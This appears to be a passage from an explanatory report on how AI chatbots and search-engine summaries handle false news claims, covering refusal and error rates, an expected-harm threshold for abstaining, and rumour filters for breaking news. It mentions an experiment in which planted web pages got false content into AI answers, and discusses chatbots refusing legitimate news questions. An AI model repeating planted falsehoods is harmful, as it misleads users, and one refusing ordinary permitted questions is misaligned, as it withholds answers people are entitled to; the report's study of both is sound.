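If the chatbots of August 2024 had answered every question and been wrong as often as they were on the ones they answered, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time. The fact that chatbots stopped declining questions would then account for about eight of the 17 points by which the rate rose in a year. The rest may have come from worse sources or harder questions, possibly the kinds that chatbots used to decline.

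Refusals had also kept some correct answers from users. The share of answers that debunked the false claim rose from 51% to 65% over the same year. For every 100 questions, users got 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be misled than to get no answer. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's toolkit on AI assistants and news lists both refusing legitimate news questions and sounding over-confident as faults.

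NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims somewhat less often in January 2026, at a rate of just over 28%. None of these rates describes ordinary use, because of the kinds of questions NewsGuard asks.

AI summaries in search engines appear less consistently. In more than 17,000 Australian search results from April to June 2025, Weinbrand found summaries for nearly half of the political and news searches, although Google had said it aimed not to show them for hard news. In NPR's July 2026 test, which included some false narratives more than six months old, Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the narratives, while Google's usually succeeded, so a search engine that shows fewer summaries does not necessarily show better ones. Google's high rate here is compatible with its low rate for trending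 topics, because a rule that applies only to new topics no longer blocks summaries once a rumour is months old.

### False alarms, harm and timing

An assistant should abstain more readily when a wrong answer would do more harm. Suppose that blaming the wrong people for a bombing does 20 times as much harm as withholding a correct answer. If the chance of a wrong answer is p, the expected harm is 20p from answering and 1 − p from abstaining. These are equal when p is 1/21, so the assistant should abstain if the chance of error is above about 5%. For a football score, where a wrong answer might do no more harm than withholding a correct one, the threshold would be 50%. These numbers are invented, but a single threshold for all subjects would be a mistake because the harm from a wrong answer varies by subject.

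A rule that blocks every recent post about a station bombing would also hide information about which entrances are open. It would be better to apply the strictest limits to claims about who did it, why, and which group they belong to, and to allow less certain evidence about closures and escape routes, provided the reply makes the uncertainty clear.

Google has had trouble with false alarms even in an easier case. Search Engine Land's *Google Search experiments with showing less relevant search results when requested* describes a test in which Google hid weak results behind a notice and a button to show them. Too many people saw the notice, and Google's Danny Sullivan said it appeared to be "overtriggering". A mistaken notice does less harm if it leaves the results visible, so developers can show that kind on fairly weak evidence and require stronger evidence before the assistant abstains.

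The speed of the response matters as much as the threshold. In the experiment with planted web pages, breaking-news topics had the highest odds of success. Google took up to 48 hours to index the more visible pages, which may be long enough for a person to notice a problem and switch on a filter. Twitter made posts searchable within seconds, so a person would usually be too late.

Automatic detection is faster, but it still lags behind events. A burst of searches or posts about a station is a good sign that something has happened there, but by the time software has measured it, some rumours are already in the index. Waiting periods and minimum scores avoid this delay because they can run all the time. They are the only measures here that can protect the first person who asks without excluding a whole day's posts. A special mode can then take over within minutes, and developers can relax it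 as police and reporters publish more.

Most developers who build on Grok can't set up this sequence. The model reads the posts on SpaceXSI's servers before the developer sees an answer, and the guide lists no time setting shorter than a day and no minimum score. To use the sequence, developers would have to fetch posts through X's interface and apply their own rules before giving the posts to a model.

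A slogan that spreads slowly doesn't trigger a breaking-news alarm, so a minimum score has to filter it out. When a user tags the bot under a hostile post, an age rule can't keep that post out of the context. The bot can still reply, for example, that the claim is 20 minutes old, that it comes from an account with no track record, and that no reliable source has been found to confirm it.
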